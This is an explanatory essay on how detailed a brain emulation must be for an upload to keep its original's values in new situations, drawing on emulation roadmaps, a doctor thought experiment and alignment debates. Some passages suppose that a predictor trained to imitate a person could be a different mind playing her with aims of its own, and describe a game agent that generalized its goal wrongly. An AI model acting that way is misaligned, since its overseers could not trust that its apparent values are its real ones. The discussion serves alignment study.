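# How Detailed Must a Brain Emulation Be for Its Values to Generalize Like the Original's?

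## What are emulation levels and value generalization?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a computer so that it behaves in essentially the way the brain did. The standard roadmap is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute judged in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that this was likely a few decades away. The original is the person whose brain is scanned, and an upload is an emulation of a particular person.

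Some people hope that uploads could be a safer kind of powerful AI, since a copy of a decent person's brain ought to have that person's values. Whether the copy has them depends on how much of the brain it reproduces. Brains have structure at every scale from regions to single molecules, and any practical emulation has to leave out detail below some scale.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. The human brain has about 86 billion of them, according to counts cited in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). A neuron collects input from other neurons, and when the total pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. One of the simplest models of this process is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly loses charge,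 and spikes and resets when it reaches the threshold.

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. At a chemical synapse, the arriving spike releases neurotransmitter molecules into a tiny gap, and these make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

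A brain learns through plasticity, which is lasting change in its synapses or cells. In one widely modelled rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens when they fire in the opposite order. Over longer periods, neurons also grow new connections and lose unused ones.

Neuromodulators are chemical signals, such as serotonin and dopamine, that alter the way many neurons respond and learn. There are hundreds of neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act as neuromodulators, and they linger because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them. One of them, oxytocin, influences how mothers bond with their newborns, so such chemicals plausibly affect what a person cares about.

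Glia are the brain cells that are not neurons. One type, astrocytes, can influence signalling and behaviour. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neuroscientists still poorly understand how much some features of the brain, including glia and neuromodulators, matter for a faithful emulation.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces a system's behaviour. An emulation does this by reproducing the internal workings that cause the behaviour, at some chosen level of detail.

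Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version in a footnote. Write the brain's state at time t as x(t), its inputs as I and its outputs as O. The brain moves from one state to the next by a rule f, and its outputs depend on its state through a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, its own update rule F and its own output rule G. It simulates the brain if the same inputs produce the same outputs, within a tolerance, from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (Noise and chaos stop any model from tracking a brain exactly, so the two authors also allow a softer version.)

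The difference matters for inputs that nobody has tried. If a model has only matched the brain's outputs on some list of inputs, F could be any rule that agrees with f on that list. The model will also match the brain on untried inputs if F is f.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the diarist's brain, so they expect the model to fail in novel situations. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

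The chosen level of detail must include everything the brain's next state depends on, because otherwise the rule f doesn't exist. Suppose the state x lists only spikes and synapse strengths, but the next state also depends on how much serotonin is present. Then no rule on x alone is the brain's rule. The modeler has to add a stand-in for the missing chemistry, and if they tune it until the output looks right, it has the same weakness as the diary model. A model can therefore be an emulation in most of its parts and a simulation in the rest.

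### A doctor, an upload and a thousand copies

Suppose someone makes an upload of a conscientious doctor who has spent thirty years on the wards. Her colleagues ask it standard medical ethics questions, such as whether to tell a frightened patient the truth, who gets the last bed in intensive care, and when to respect a refusal of treatment. The upload answers each one as she would. It also remembers her patients, reads a chart as well as she does, and jokes the way she does. It passes all of these ordinary tests, meaning checks of memory, skill, personality and judgment in familiar situations.

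Then the company that runs the upload proposes starting a thousand copies and editing each one so that a patient's death no longer distresses it. The copies could then work longer hours. Does the upload agree?

No doctor has ever faced this situation. Consent is the obvious principle to apply, but although the upload can speak for itself, it is unclear whether its consent can bind a copy that will wake up already edited. It is also unclear whether the edit treats burnout or damages a conscience, and thirty years of practice offer analogies for both answers.

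Value generalization is the way a person's preferences and moral judgments extend to situations unlike those that formed them. The upload's values generalize like the original's if it decides the thousand-copy question as the doctor would have, given the same position, facts and time to think. The decision doesn't have to be a good one, since a perfect upload of a callous doctor would be callous about its copies.

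The doctor and her upload can match or differ in three ways. The first is in their stored preferences, meaning what each already cares about and how strongly. For example, each may value honesty with patients over the patients' comfort, or patients' welfare over the hospital's income. The second is in how they apply those preferences to new cases, which includes noticing what a strange case resembles, sensing that something about it is wrong, and deciding what to weigh. The third is in how their preferences and habits of judgment change with experience.

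A mismatch looks different in each. If the upload cares less about honesty than the doctor does, the question about the frightened patient may well expose it, because familiar cases draw directly on stored preferences. If the stored preferences are intact but the upload sees the edit as a treatment where the doctor would have seen an assault, the failure is one of application, which the ethics quiz did not test. Or suppose the upload refuses the edit, as the doctor would have, but then spends six months working beside edited copies who seem content and comes to accept the idea, whereas she would have kept refusing. A test on the first day cannot catch this mismatch in change with experience, since the two would still give the same answers then.

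This division is for convenience, and the brain may not be divided the same way. As a first guess, though, the three parts depend on different mechanisms. Stored preferences should depend heavily on wiring and synapse strengths, which are thought to hold lasting memories. Applying those preferences should depend on how the whole network, including its neuromodulators, behaves at the time. Changing them with experience requires plasticity. If this is roughly right, a model that leaves out one layer of the brain may damage one part of value generalization without affecting the others.

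### The eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom sort possible emulations by level of detail, meaning the finest layer of brain mechanism that the model represents explicitly. They adapted the scheme from one John Fiala introduced at the Oxford workshop. The levels run from coarse to fine, and from level 4 onward each includes what the previous level contains and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
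|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in high-level terms, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each region as a functional unit, with the links between regions that the whole species shares |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity as an average over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds firing properties, firing states and the changing states of synapses |
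| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment of the cell |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins fit together into larger complexes |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those complexes sit and the internal geometry of the cell |
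| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the positions of molecules, or a mechanical model of every molecule in the brain |
| 11 | Quantum | Adds quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A level 2 model contains nothing specific to the doctor, because the links between its regions are common to all humans. Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons belong to level 4. The coarse levels require a lot of understanding, since somebody has to know what a brain region computes before they can write it as a module. Finer levels require less understanding but far more data and computing power, so much that level 11 may be fundamentally out of reach.

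The table does not mention glia by name. Its levels rank models by how finely they represent the parts they include, so a model could describe the proteins of every neuron and still leave out every astrocyte.

Emulation at any level above the bottom one can work only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that large, slow events don't depend on the details of small, fast ones. Computers have this property, so an engineer can predict what a program will do from the bits alone, without tracking the individual currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids don't, and nobody can predict their large swirls without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom call it a key assumption that the brain has at least one cut-off, somewhere between the atom and the whole organ, below which the details can be ignored. They accept that brain emulation would be infeasible without one.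 They think a cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simplified model of each synapse's effects could replace its detailed chemistry. They also mention, as worrying evidence against scale separation, that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses.

An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at the start, and that mature emulations could then run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain takes at least level 4, and that capturing everything that ion channels, internal chemical messengers and protein changes contribute to computation probably takes level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for an individual at level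 5.

People still quote the "4 to 6" figure, but it is the opinion of a small group in 2007 (the roadmap thanks thirteen workshop participants by name). They were considering brain emulation in general, at a meeting that set aside ethics and personal identity. An emulation detailed enough to be a working, recognisable person might still decide differently from the original about the thousand copies.

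### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom also list nine success criteria, from an inventory of parts up to the survival of the person. The last column below applies each criterion to an upload whose values differ somewhat from the doctor's.

| Criterion | What it takes | Could an upload with altered values meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions | Yes; it concerns data about brains |
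| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Yes, for the same reason |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined | Yes, for the same reason |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Yes |
| 4. Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn | Yes; humans hold all sorts of values |
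| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other brain's, with most memories and skills intact | Yes, if the alteration is modest |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | Filling a social role, such as a job; at the limit, people who know the original cannot tell the difference | Yes, unless they happen to ask the right question |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had | Probably |
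| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person | Disputed |

Criterion 5 protects the doctor's values only weakly. Its main test is whether the upload resembles her more than it resembles anyone else, and an upload that took a laxer view of editing copies would still pass easily. The criterion also requires most of her memories and skills but doesn't mention her values. Sandberg and Bostrom list "correct internal and behaviour responses" as a relevant property. Read strictly, as covering every situation that could arise, that phrase would rule out any change of values. But they don't say which situations it covers, and anyone who checks it in practice will check familiar ones.

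Criterion 6a is the one an employer would care about, since a hospital, for example, needs an upload that does the doctor's job. It is probably also the easiest of the higher criteria for an upload with altered values to pass. Even the strictest version, a Turing test in which the doctor's acquaintances try to tell the upload from her, covers only ordinary situations unless someone brings up the thousand copies.

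People's values change over a lifetime and most of us still count them as the same people, so an upload with somewhat different values might well be a continuation of the doctor, as 6c requires. The roadmap leaves 6a, 6b and 6c largely unexamined because they are hard to define precisely.

These gaps matter because the criterion a team adopts affects which level it chooses. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model with all the *relevant* properties of the original, and they note that the detail it needs depends on the criterion. A team aiming for 6a would have good reason to drop any mechanism that doesn't affect the doctor's work, including one that would have determined her answer about the copies.

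### The 2025 definition, and whether it requires plasticity

The most thorough successor to the roadmap sets a floor. In the finished version of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, list five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". It must

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
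- include a diversity of cell types
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without branches (a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron qualifies)
- run at the timescale of spikes.

This already excludes some impressive models. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. But Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team inferred the wiring from brain scans about a million times coarser than the width of a cell. The model therefore doesn't contain any particular person's connectome.

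The five stated requirements for a minimal emulation don't include plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model whose synapses never change could qualify. Zanichelli and colleagues do include both among the seven biological dimensions on which they grade models in their preprint. One dimension runs from completely static synapses to the full growth and pruning of connections, and another runs from no neuromodulators to several interacting systems with feedback.

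If the doctor's stored preferences lie in her synapses, a frozen upload could have them all. It might pass every ordinary test and turn down the company's proposal for the same reasons she would. But it could not change with experience. Six months among the edited copies would neither win it over nor harden its position, because it could not retain what it learned.

The paper explicitly treats a model that meets the minimum as only a candidate, so this would not count as a faithful upload. Faithfulness is measured separately, by how well the model's predictions match the living brain. The paper also grades what a model does separately from what it contains, and two of the scales for what it does come close to the parts of value generalization. One measures whether the model behaves correctly outside familiar conditions, which bears on applying values to new cases. The other measures whether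 it keeps learning for seconds, days or years. The minimum requires nothing on either scale.

The definition of "whole brain" also allows parts of the brain to be missing. The preprint required a model to include 90 percent of the neurons. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum and 16 billion are in the cortex, which leaves fewer than one billion elsewhere, so a modeller could have omitted every other region and still met the requirement. The finished report requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, which makes it harder to leave out whole regions, but an upload of the doctor could still lack about four billion neurons.

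Other descriptions from the same project are more demanding. The short summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* includes changes in connections over time among the things that emulations replicate. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons offers a stricter working definition of "biologically faithful" emulation, since no official one exists. It requires the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulator systems, diverse non-neural cells, neurons with several compartments each, and a virtual body. In his essay, Schons argues for a shorter list of features that any viable emulation must have: a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, plasticity, modulatory systems such as hormones, and certain cells other than neurons. He writes that no existing model of any animal contains them all.

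## Why would a copied brain keep its values in new situations?

People who expect an upload to keep its original's values usually have a simple argument in mind:

1. The mechanisms of a person's brain produce that person's judgments, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
2. An emulation runs the same mechanisms, from the same starting state.
3. So the emulation will judge a new situation as the person would have.

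Copying a brain can preserve the person's values even if nobody knows what they are. Suppose something in the doctor's brain would make her refuse to let the company edit a thousand copies of her. Copying her brain copies that too, even if she has never noticed it and no ethics quiz has ever tested for it.

Anyone who thinks behaviour has physical causes will accept something close to premise 1. The premise needs a small correction because a brain also responds to hormones and sensations from its body, so the emulation must receive realistic substitutes for these. The conclusion then follows, because a model with the brain's update rule and starting state will also match it on inputs new to both, apart from differences caused by the noise in any brain.

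The conclusion is only that the copy would keep the original's values, whether or not those values are good. The essay *3. Uploading* points out that uploads aren't aligned with humans in general, because humans aren't aligned with each other.

### When the mechanisms are only roughly the same

The argument's weak point is premise 2. A practical emulation reproduces the brain's mechanisms only down to a chosen level of detail and replaces the rest with something simpler. The conclusion therefore follows only if we add the premise that these simplifications don't affect how the person would judge new situations.

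Where that further premise fails determines how much the argument weakens. If the upload lacks a mechanism that slightly affects every judgment, it will differ from the doctor only in close calls. But a mechanism might have almost no effect on ordinary days and a large effect during, say, weeks of isolation. An upload without it would match her in nearly all situations but go wrong in some that nobody has listed.

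Some modelers expect an emulation's ability to generalize to decline gradually as it loses detail. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, compare two ways to forecast the weather. A statistical model extrapolates from the temperature and rainfall of previous days, while a mechanistic model simulates the currents in the atmosphere. The two might make similar forecasts, but Linssen and Koene expect a more detailed mechanistic model to do better in situations it wasn't fitted to. This is a reason to prefer emulating a brain to imitating its behavior, and to prefer a more detailed emulation.

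It isn't a guarantee, as the same paper makes clear. A modeler builds a model for some range of uses, and nothing in its construction ensures that it works outside that range. For example, a detailed neuron model may divide one cell into thousands of compartments, which modelers merge to save computing time. The error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. The answer depends partly on the inputs the modeler uses to check the simplified cell. If those inputs are all familiar, the check supports the simplification only for familiar inputs.

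In the extreme case, an emulation has no original. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to averages across their brains. Her processing is incoherent at first, so the company adjusts her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years until she thinks clearly. It then tests her values in staged situations, erasing her memory and altering her parameters whenever she chooses badly. Bradley and Saad use the story to show how easily such a process could wrong her. It also shows how little the safety argument covers, because although Emma has a humanlike brain, there is no person whose judgments she could be expected to share. Her makers therefore have to shape her values by training and testing, much as they would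 for any other AI.

### Weak and strong upload sufficiency

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth gives a recent version of the argument in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). He describes a fast emulation of a person as an existence proof that a more intelligent agent can share a less intelligent one's goals almost perfectly. He also suspects that it is essentially the only such case.

Wyeth distinguishes two versions of the claim. *Weak upload sufficiency* is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If such an emulation became the most powerful agent in the world, it would protect the original rather than take her apart for raw materials. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts purely to carry out what the original wanted before the upload. Wyeth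 is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one holds approximately for some people but not for others.

Both claims are about how an upload treats its original, which is a separate question from whether its values generalize like hers. Many of our values refer to ourselves. If the doctor wants to live in her house and be the one who raises her daughter, a perfect upload wants those things too, and the two of them can come into conflict. So a flawless copy can fail the strong test. A fairly poor copy might still pass the weak one, since a little affection for the original could survive a lot of damage. A coarse emulation might therefore be enough for someone who only needs weak sufficiency, but the thousand-copies decision requires more than that.

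Wyeth also expects that an upload made once and left alone would drift away from the original's state of mind. He suspects that under most conditions strong sufficiency would decay into weak sufficiency or, in some cases, something worse. A commenter added that a copy running much faster than its original would diverge sooner because it would have lived through more. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since the person doing the endorsing already has the new values.

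An upload can drift in this way and still generalize perfectly. If the doctor would have changed in the same way after the same experiences, the upload is still faithful to her, even though she might now dislike it. But an upload that drifts because its learning mechanisms differ from hers is a failed copy. An observer who sees only that the two now disagree can't easily tell which has happened.

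Wyeth's central argument is that a brain simulation matches the human on unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones "because you use the same brain on new tasks". He is "setting aside continual learning for a moment", so the claim covers how a person applies existing values to a new case, but not how those values change with experience.

In the discussion below the essay, Wyeth says that human values may be about as complex as the mind itself, so that evaluating them exactly means more or less running the mind. This supports his case against simpler substitutes for an upload, but it also counts against saving effort with a coarse upload. If the values are spread through most of the mind's detail, a builder who discards detail probably discards some of the values too.

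### Deducing a response and guessing it

Instead of copying a brain's mechanisms, a developer could train a neural network to imitate the person. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what the person did in many example situations. Many rules will fit those examples, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of its architecture and training method to favor some rules over others.

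A network could be trained on brain activity as well as behaviour. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written conversation about a plan by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to upload humans before 2040, the organiser asked about training a very large network to predict neural activity the way language models predict words. Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this approach gave less reason to expect a humanlike system. Training might produce something that resembles a brain in its inputs and outputs but works differently inside and "behaves unpredictably in unseen situations". She meant that the mismatch would result from the system's data and training, not from an intent to deceive. She thought an emulation had the advantage of resembling us in structure as well as behaviour, to the extent that it was faithful.

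Davidad agreed that the network could still generalize wrongly, though he thought neural activity was somewhat better training material than words because it carries more information about the processes that generate behaviour. He saw a difference in kind when researchers can measure whatever is "logically upstream" of the brain's information processing, meaning the physical structure that causes the activity. They can then deduce what the brain will do instead of inferring it from examples, so the inductive biases of any learning software stop mattering.

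Suppose a lab feeds a neuron weak and moderate currents, and the neuron fires faster as the current rises. A neural network trained on these recordings will probably predict that a very strong current makes the neuron fire faster still. Many neurons instead fall silent, because the strong current holds their voltage so high that their sodium channels, the pores that start each spike, cannot reset. Someone who had measured the channels could have predicted this without applying the strong current.

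However, deduction can still give a wrong prediction if the model leaves out a relevant mechanism. The leaky integrate-and-fire model of a neuron has no sodium channels, so a modeler who reasons correctly from it will predict rapid firing and be as wrong as the network.

| Route | What the builder measures | What determines the response to a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a person's words and actions | Behaviour | Whichever rule training finds among those that fit |
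| Network trained on neural activity | Behaviour and internal activity | The same, though fewer rules fit |
| Emulation built from a scan | Parts and connections | The measured mechanism, plus whatever replaces the unmeasured parts |

In practice the routes overlap. Davidad's plan includes a machine-learning team that would learn to convert a map of a brain, labelled with the densities of its proteins, into equations that predict its activity. That step involves guessing from examples how cells behave, which is narrower than guessing a person's choices, and researchers could check it on small lumps of living brain tissue grown in the lab. An emulation loses more of davidad's advantage as its builders train larger parts of it.

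Anders Sandberg, the roadmap's co-author, was less worried about the risk of a "humanish" system, one that seems human but works differently. He argued that researchers could experiment on the emulation to see whether its responses have the same causes as a biological brain's. He also cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake something across many cases is to be it. A system that must show humanlike grief, humour, loyalty and embarrassment in a huge range of situations may have no simpler way to do it than to have those traits.

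This seems right as far as it goes, and it goes further for an emulation with a brain's structure than for a network without one. But its force depends on how much the system has to fake. A finite set of ordinary tests may leave plenty of room for a cheap imitation. More importantly, the principle favours a system with *human* traits, when the safety argument needs the doctor's. A second doctor, equally kind and with a similar sense of humour, would show all the traits on the list and might still agree to the edit. (Sandberg has a worry of his own in the same conversation, that endless parameter-fiddling could hide a bad model behind a very good fit.)

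### The alien actress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more radical objection to imitation in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting a person is harder than being one. Someone asked to make up nonsense words might effortlessly say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that heard the first three words and gave a 20 percent chance that the next was "mongo" would be doing something far more difficult.

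The same asymmetry applies to mistakes, since a person just makes them, but a predictor must know which ones the person will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who works out a character's errors and performs them without being error-prone herself. Because language models are trained to predict, he would be surprised if they ended up thinking as humans do. If he is right, an imitation of the doctor might be a different sort of mind playing her, with her values as part of the role.

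Wyeth accepts the argument and restates it in terms of how much computing is needed. A simulation of the doctor can produce a plausible sentence of hers in a single run, but predicting her words takes more computation. Suppose she has said ten words and the learner must estimate the probabilities for the eleventh. The obvious method is to run the simulation many times, discard every run that doesn't begin with the same ten words, and count what comes next in the rest. If each of the ten words had a one-in-five chance, only about one run in ten million would remain. Training therefore favours a system that finds a more efficient way to predict her, and such a system could have aims of its own.

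Wyeth's answer is to make the person easier to predict. If an agent is deterministic, one run of the simulation gives the right answer every time, so a system that only acts like the person has no advantage over a plain copy. People aren't deterministic given only what an observer can see, but they come closer given a recording of their brain activity, so Wyeth would supply the learner with such recordings. The learner could then just read off a decision the brain had already made, so he would use older and older recordings as training went on. He would also start with an untrained network, so that the system doesn't begin much smarter than the person.

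The proposal is clever, but its two halves conflict. As the recordings get older, the person becomes less predictable again, and the pressure towards an actress should return. Wyeth claims only that there may be a region near perfect prediction where a simulation wins. He thinks getting imitation to generalize properly then looks like a fairly conventional machine-learning problem. A commenter objected that generalizing to new conditions is a notorious problem in machine learning, and that he had heard of little progress on it. Wyeth thinks generalization is improving quickly in practice.

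Critics have also questioned how much Yudkowsky's premise proves. Commenters on his essay granted that a prediction task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, which he confirmed was his point. But one of them noted that this describes the training task and doesn't settle what kind of system the training produces. The dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* discusses this question. Its optimist, Simplicia, points to small networks that learn addition on a clock face from a subset of the possible sums. Researchers looked inside these networks and found a method for adding that also works on sums the networks never saw. Her opponent, Doomimir, replies that messier tasks have no unique solution. They then discuss a game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level, but kept running to the right when the designers moved the coin. Simplicia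 says that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games is enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the problem beforehand.

That question is hard for anyone imitating a person's values. The game's designers could move the coin because they knew what they wanted the agent to do. To vary the doctor's training cases in the same way, a developer would have to know which unfamiliar situations matter and get her real answers to them. The purpose of copying her was to avoid having to do this.

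None of this applies to an emulation built purely from a scan. It isn't rewarded for predicting the doctor, so nothing pushes it towards becoming a different mind that imitates her. It can still differ from her if parts of it are missing or wrong.

### Hanson's case for dropping detail

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a copy of a brain can safely leave out many of the original's parts. His argument came out of a 2011 exchange with the writer Timothy Lee, who had claimed that brain emulation will never work. Lee said that engineers can emulate a computer because its designers specified which details matter. Brains have no specification, he argued, so a modeler has to guess what to leave out, and small errors will grow as they do in weather forecasts.

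Hanson (2011), in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, replied that evolution did the designers' job. A brain is a signal processor, which must maintain particular relations between its inputs and outputs. Like any physical object, it can vary in vastly more ways than it has signals. If all that other variation leaked into the signals, the brain couldn't do its work, so natural selection must have isolated the signals from it. The weather has no such isolation because it has no function to protect. A modeler needs only to identify the brain's signals and reproduce how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it would be enough to understand how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why the whole brain works.

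Lee (2011) still disagreed in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*. Hanson quotes him objecting that biologists know a great deal about proteins but could not compute how they fold. Hanson answered that protein folding, like the weather, did not evolve to process signals.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that an emulation must track every molecule. It is less clear how far evolution isolates signals. The engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design circuits on a reprogrammable chip, and one of them came to rely on stray electrical effects that a human designer would have tried to suppress. Brains have to keep working through fevers and knocks to the head, so natural selection probably favored isolation more strongly than Thompson's experiment did. But the isolation need not be complete, and Hanson allows exceptions and says that nobody knows how many signals a brain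 has.

His evidence is about performance. About 200,000 people used artificial ears at the time, and these work without simulating the physics of a real ear. People also function nearly as well after a blow to the head, or with chemicals in their blood that interfere with neurotransmitters. He writes that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most of what most jobs require. This evidence is enough for his question, which is whether emulations could replace workers across the economy. He thinks the equivalent of "human brains on mild drugs" would be plenty for that.

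For values, the drug example supports the opposite conclusion. Many people can do their jobs after a few drinks but will also agree to things they would refuse sober. If an upload differs from the doctor as much as a mild drug would change her, a hospital may be satisfied with its work, but we can't assume it will give the answer she would about the copies.

### Fast signals and slow influences

Isolation also doesn't imply that all the brain's signals are fast. In the conversation about his plan, davidad makes a related argument based on speed. People react quickly, so their neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse farther than across a synapse. He infers that the processing behind thought happens at membranes and synapses.

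But something too slow to carry a signal during a decision can still affect the decision. Let s stand for the fast state of the brain, such as its voltages and spikes, and m for the slow state, such as the levels of certain chemicals. A simple picture of how they change is

ds/dt = f(s, I, m),  dm/dt = ε h(s, m)

where I is the input, f and h are the rules of change, and ε is a small number that makes m change slowly. Over a few seconds m barely moves, so a modeler can treat it as fixed. They can't leave it out, because f depends on it, and a wrong value of m gives wrong spikes from the first moment. Nor can they keep it fixed for long. If m shifts noticeably over an hour, a model that holds it constant may be accurate for a minute's conversation and badly off by the end of a night shift.

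Scale separation lets a modeler ignore small, *fast* events when predicting large, slow ones. It doesn't justify ignoring a chemical that builds up over hours, because this process is small but slow, and it affects faster ones.

Hanson's argument, properly applied, leads to the same conclusion. If a slow chemical signals to the brain that the body is hungry or in danger, it is one of the signals that evolution would have tended to protect, and a faithful emulation has to include it. The modeler can leave out variation that carries no signal. The argument doesn't establish which slow processes carry signals, but some of those involved in motivation probably do, since hunger, fear and attachment all last much longer than a neural spike.

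Several readers of the conversation made a similar objection. One said that most of what we care about takes more than five minutes of thought and may need lasting changes in synapses. Another pointed out that learning often takes hours and isn't always stored in synapses or membranes. In the worm *C. elegans*, resetting a temperature preference takes several hours and requires a neuron to make new proteins. A model of only the worm's fast signals would never change that preference, though a worm's temperature preference differs from a person's moral views.

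The readers then considered an International Mathematical Olympiad contestant who is uploaded just before the exam, where the upload cannot change its synapses. One reader guessed that the upload would do about as well as the original, because a past gold medallist had seemed to describe solving problems by introspecting hard until the answers appeared. Another had no firm view about the exam, but thought that much of the figuring out had happened during the months of study before it, and that an upload that couldn't learn new subjects that way would not be very useful. Davidad said he expected uploads made by any process he knew of to be unable to learn or form memories.

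An upload of the doctor with the same limitation might accurately reproduce her first reaction to the company's proposal. But the doctor herself might think it over for a few nights, talk to colleagues, and change her answer.

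## How close is close enough when brains are noisy?

If the doctor might answer the company one way tonight and another way next week, she has no single answer that her upload must match. Any test of the upload therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, but it is hard to tolerate a person's ordinary wavering without also tolerating a change in what she cares about.

### One extra spike

Brains amplify small disturbances. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, studied the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in a single neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in total among the neurons it connects to. Each of those spikes then disturbs other neurons.

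A simulated brain, unlike a living one, can be rerun from the same state with one spike changed. In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) built a model with a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, basing its long-range wiring on a scan of a human brain. They switched off all random input, so that two runs from the same starting state would be identical, and then added one spike to one neuron in one of the runs. The extra spike set off a cascade of added and missing spikes until the activity of every neuron had changed. On average, the overall electrical activity took 400 milliseconds to drift one standard deviation from its original course. Removing a spike had the same effect, and neither the neuron's type nor its location made a significant difference. Larger networks diverged faster.

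The model had no eyes or ears, and a shared stream of sights and sounds might keep the activity of two real brains more similar than this. But a real brain is also much larger and always has random disturbances. So even if the builders copied every cell of the doctor's brain perfectly, her upload's spikes would soon stop matching hers, probably before either had finished reading the company's proposal. A second copy of the upload would also diverge from the first if it received different noise.

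Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure whether their result meant that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and only the statistics of firing count, or that every spike helps shape what the brain does next. London and colleagues favour something like the first view, arguing that a cortex this noisy probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire rather than in the exact timing of spikes.

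A brain can represent things stably even when its spikes are erratic. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network with far more neurons than features to represent. Many different spike patterns then represent the same thing, so the network's representation of a stimulus stays stable even though its spiking varies a great deal.

Some apparent noise may be variation caused by an animal's movements or sensations. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice while closely tracking how the animals moved their whiskers. Responses to touch varied less than a random process would, and often by as little as is theoretically possible. Given the same inputs, an emulation should be able to reproduce variation that comes from movement or sensation, but it can match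 the rest only on average.

### Matching a spread of answers

The standard has to be statistical. Let p(s) be the probability that the original would choose a given option in situation s, and q(s) the probability that the upload would. The upload is close enough if the difference between p(s) and q(s) is small in every situation that matters. Suppose the doctor would refuse the edit in 70 of 100 imaginary reruns of the same evening. An upload that also refuses in 70 of 100 matches the doctor exactly, even though the two might well disagree on any one evening.

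An upload that always refuses does not match an original who only sometimes refuses, even if refusing is the better decision. The obvious way to score a copy, counting how often it agrees with the original, can miss this because the score is higher for a copy that always gives the original's most common answer. If someone answers yes to a question 80 percent of the time and we ask her twice, her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. A perfect copy would also agree with her 68 percent of the time, but a crude imitation that always says yes would agree with her 80 percent of the time.

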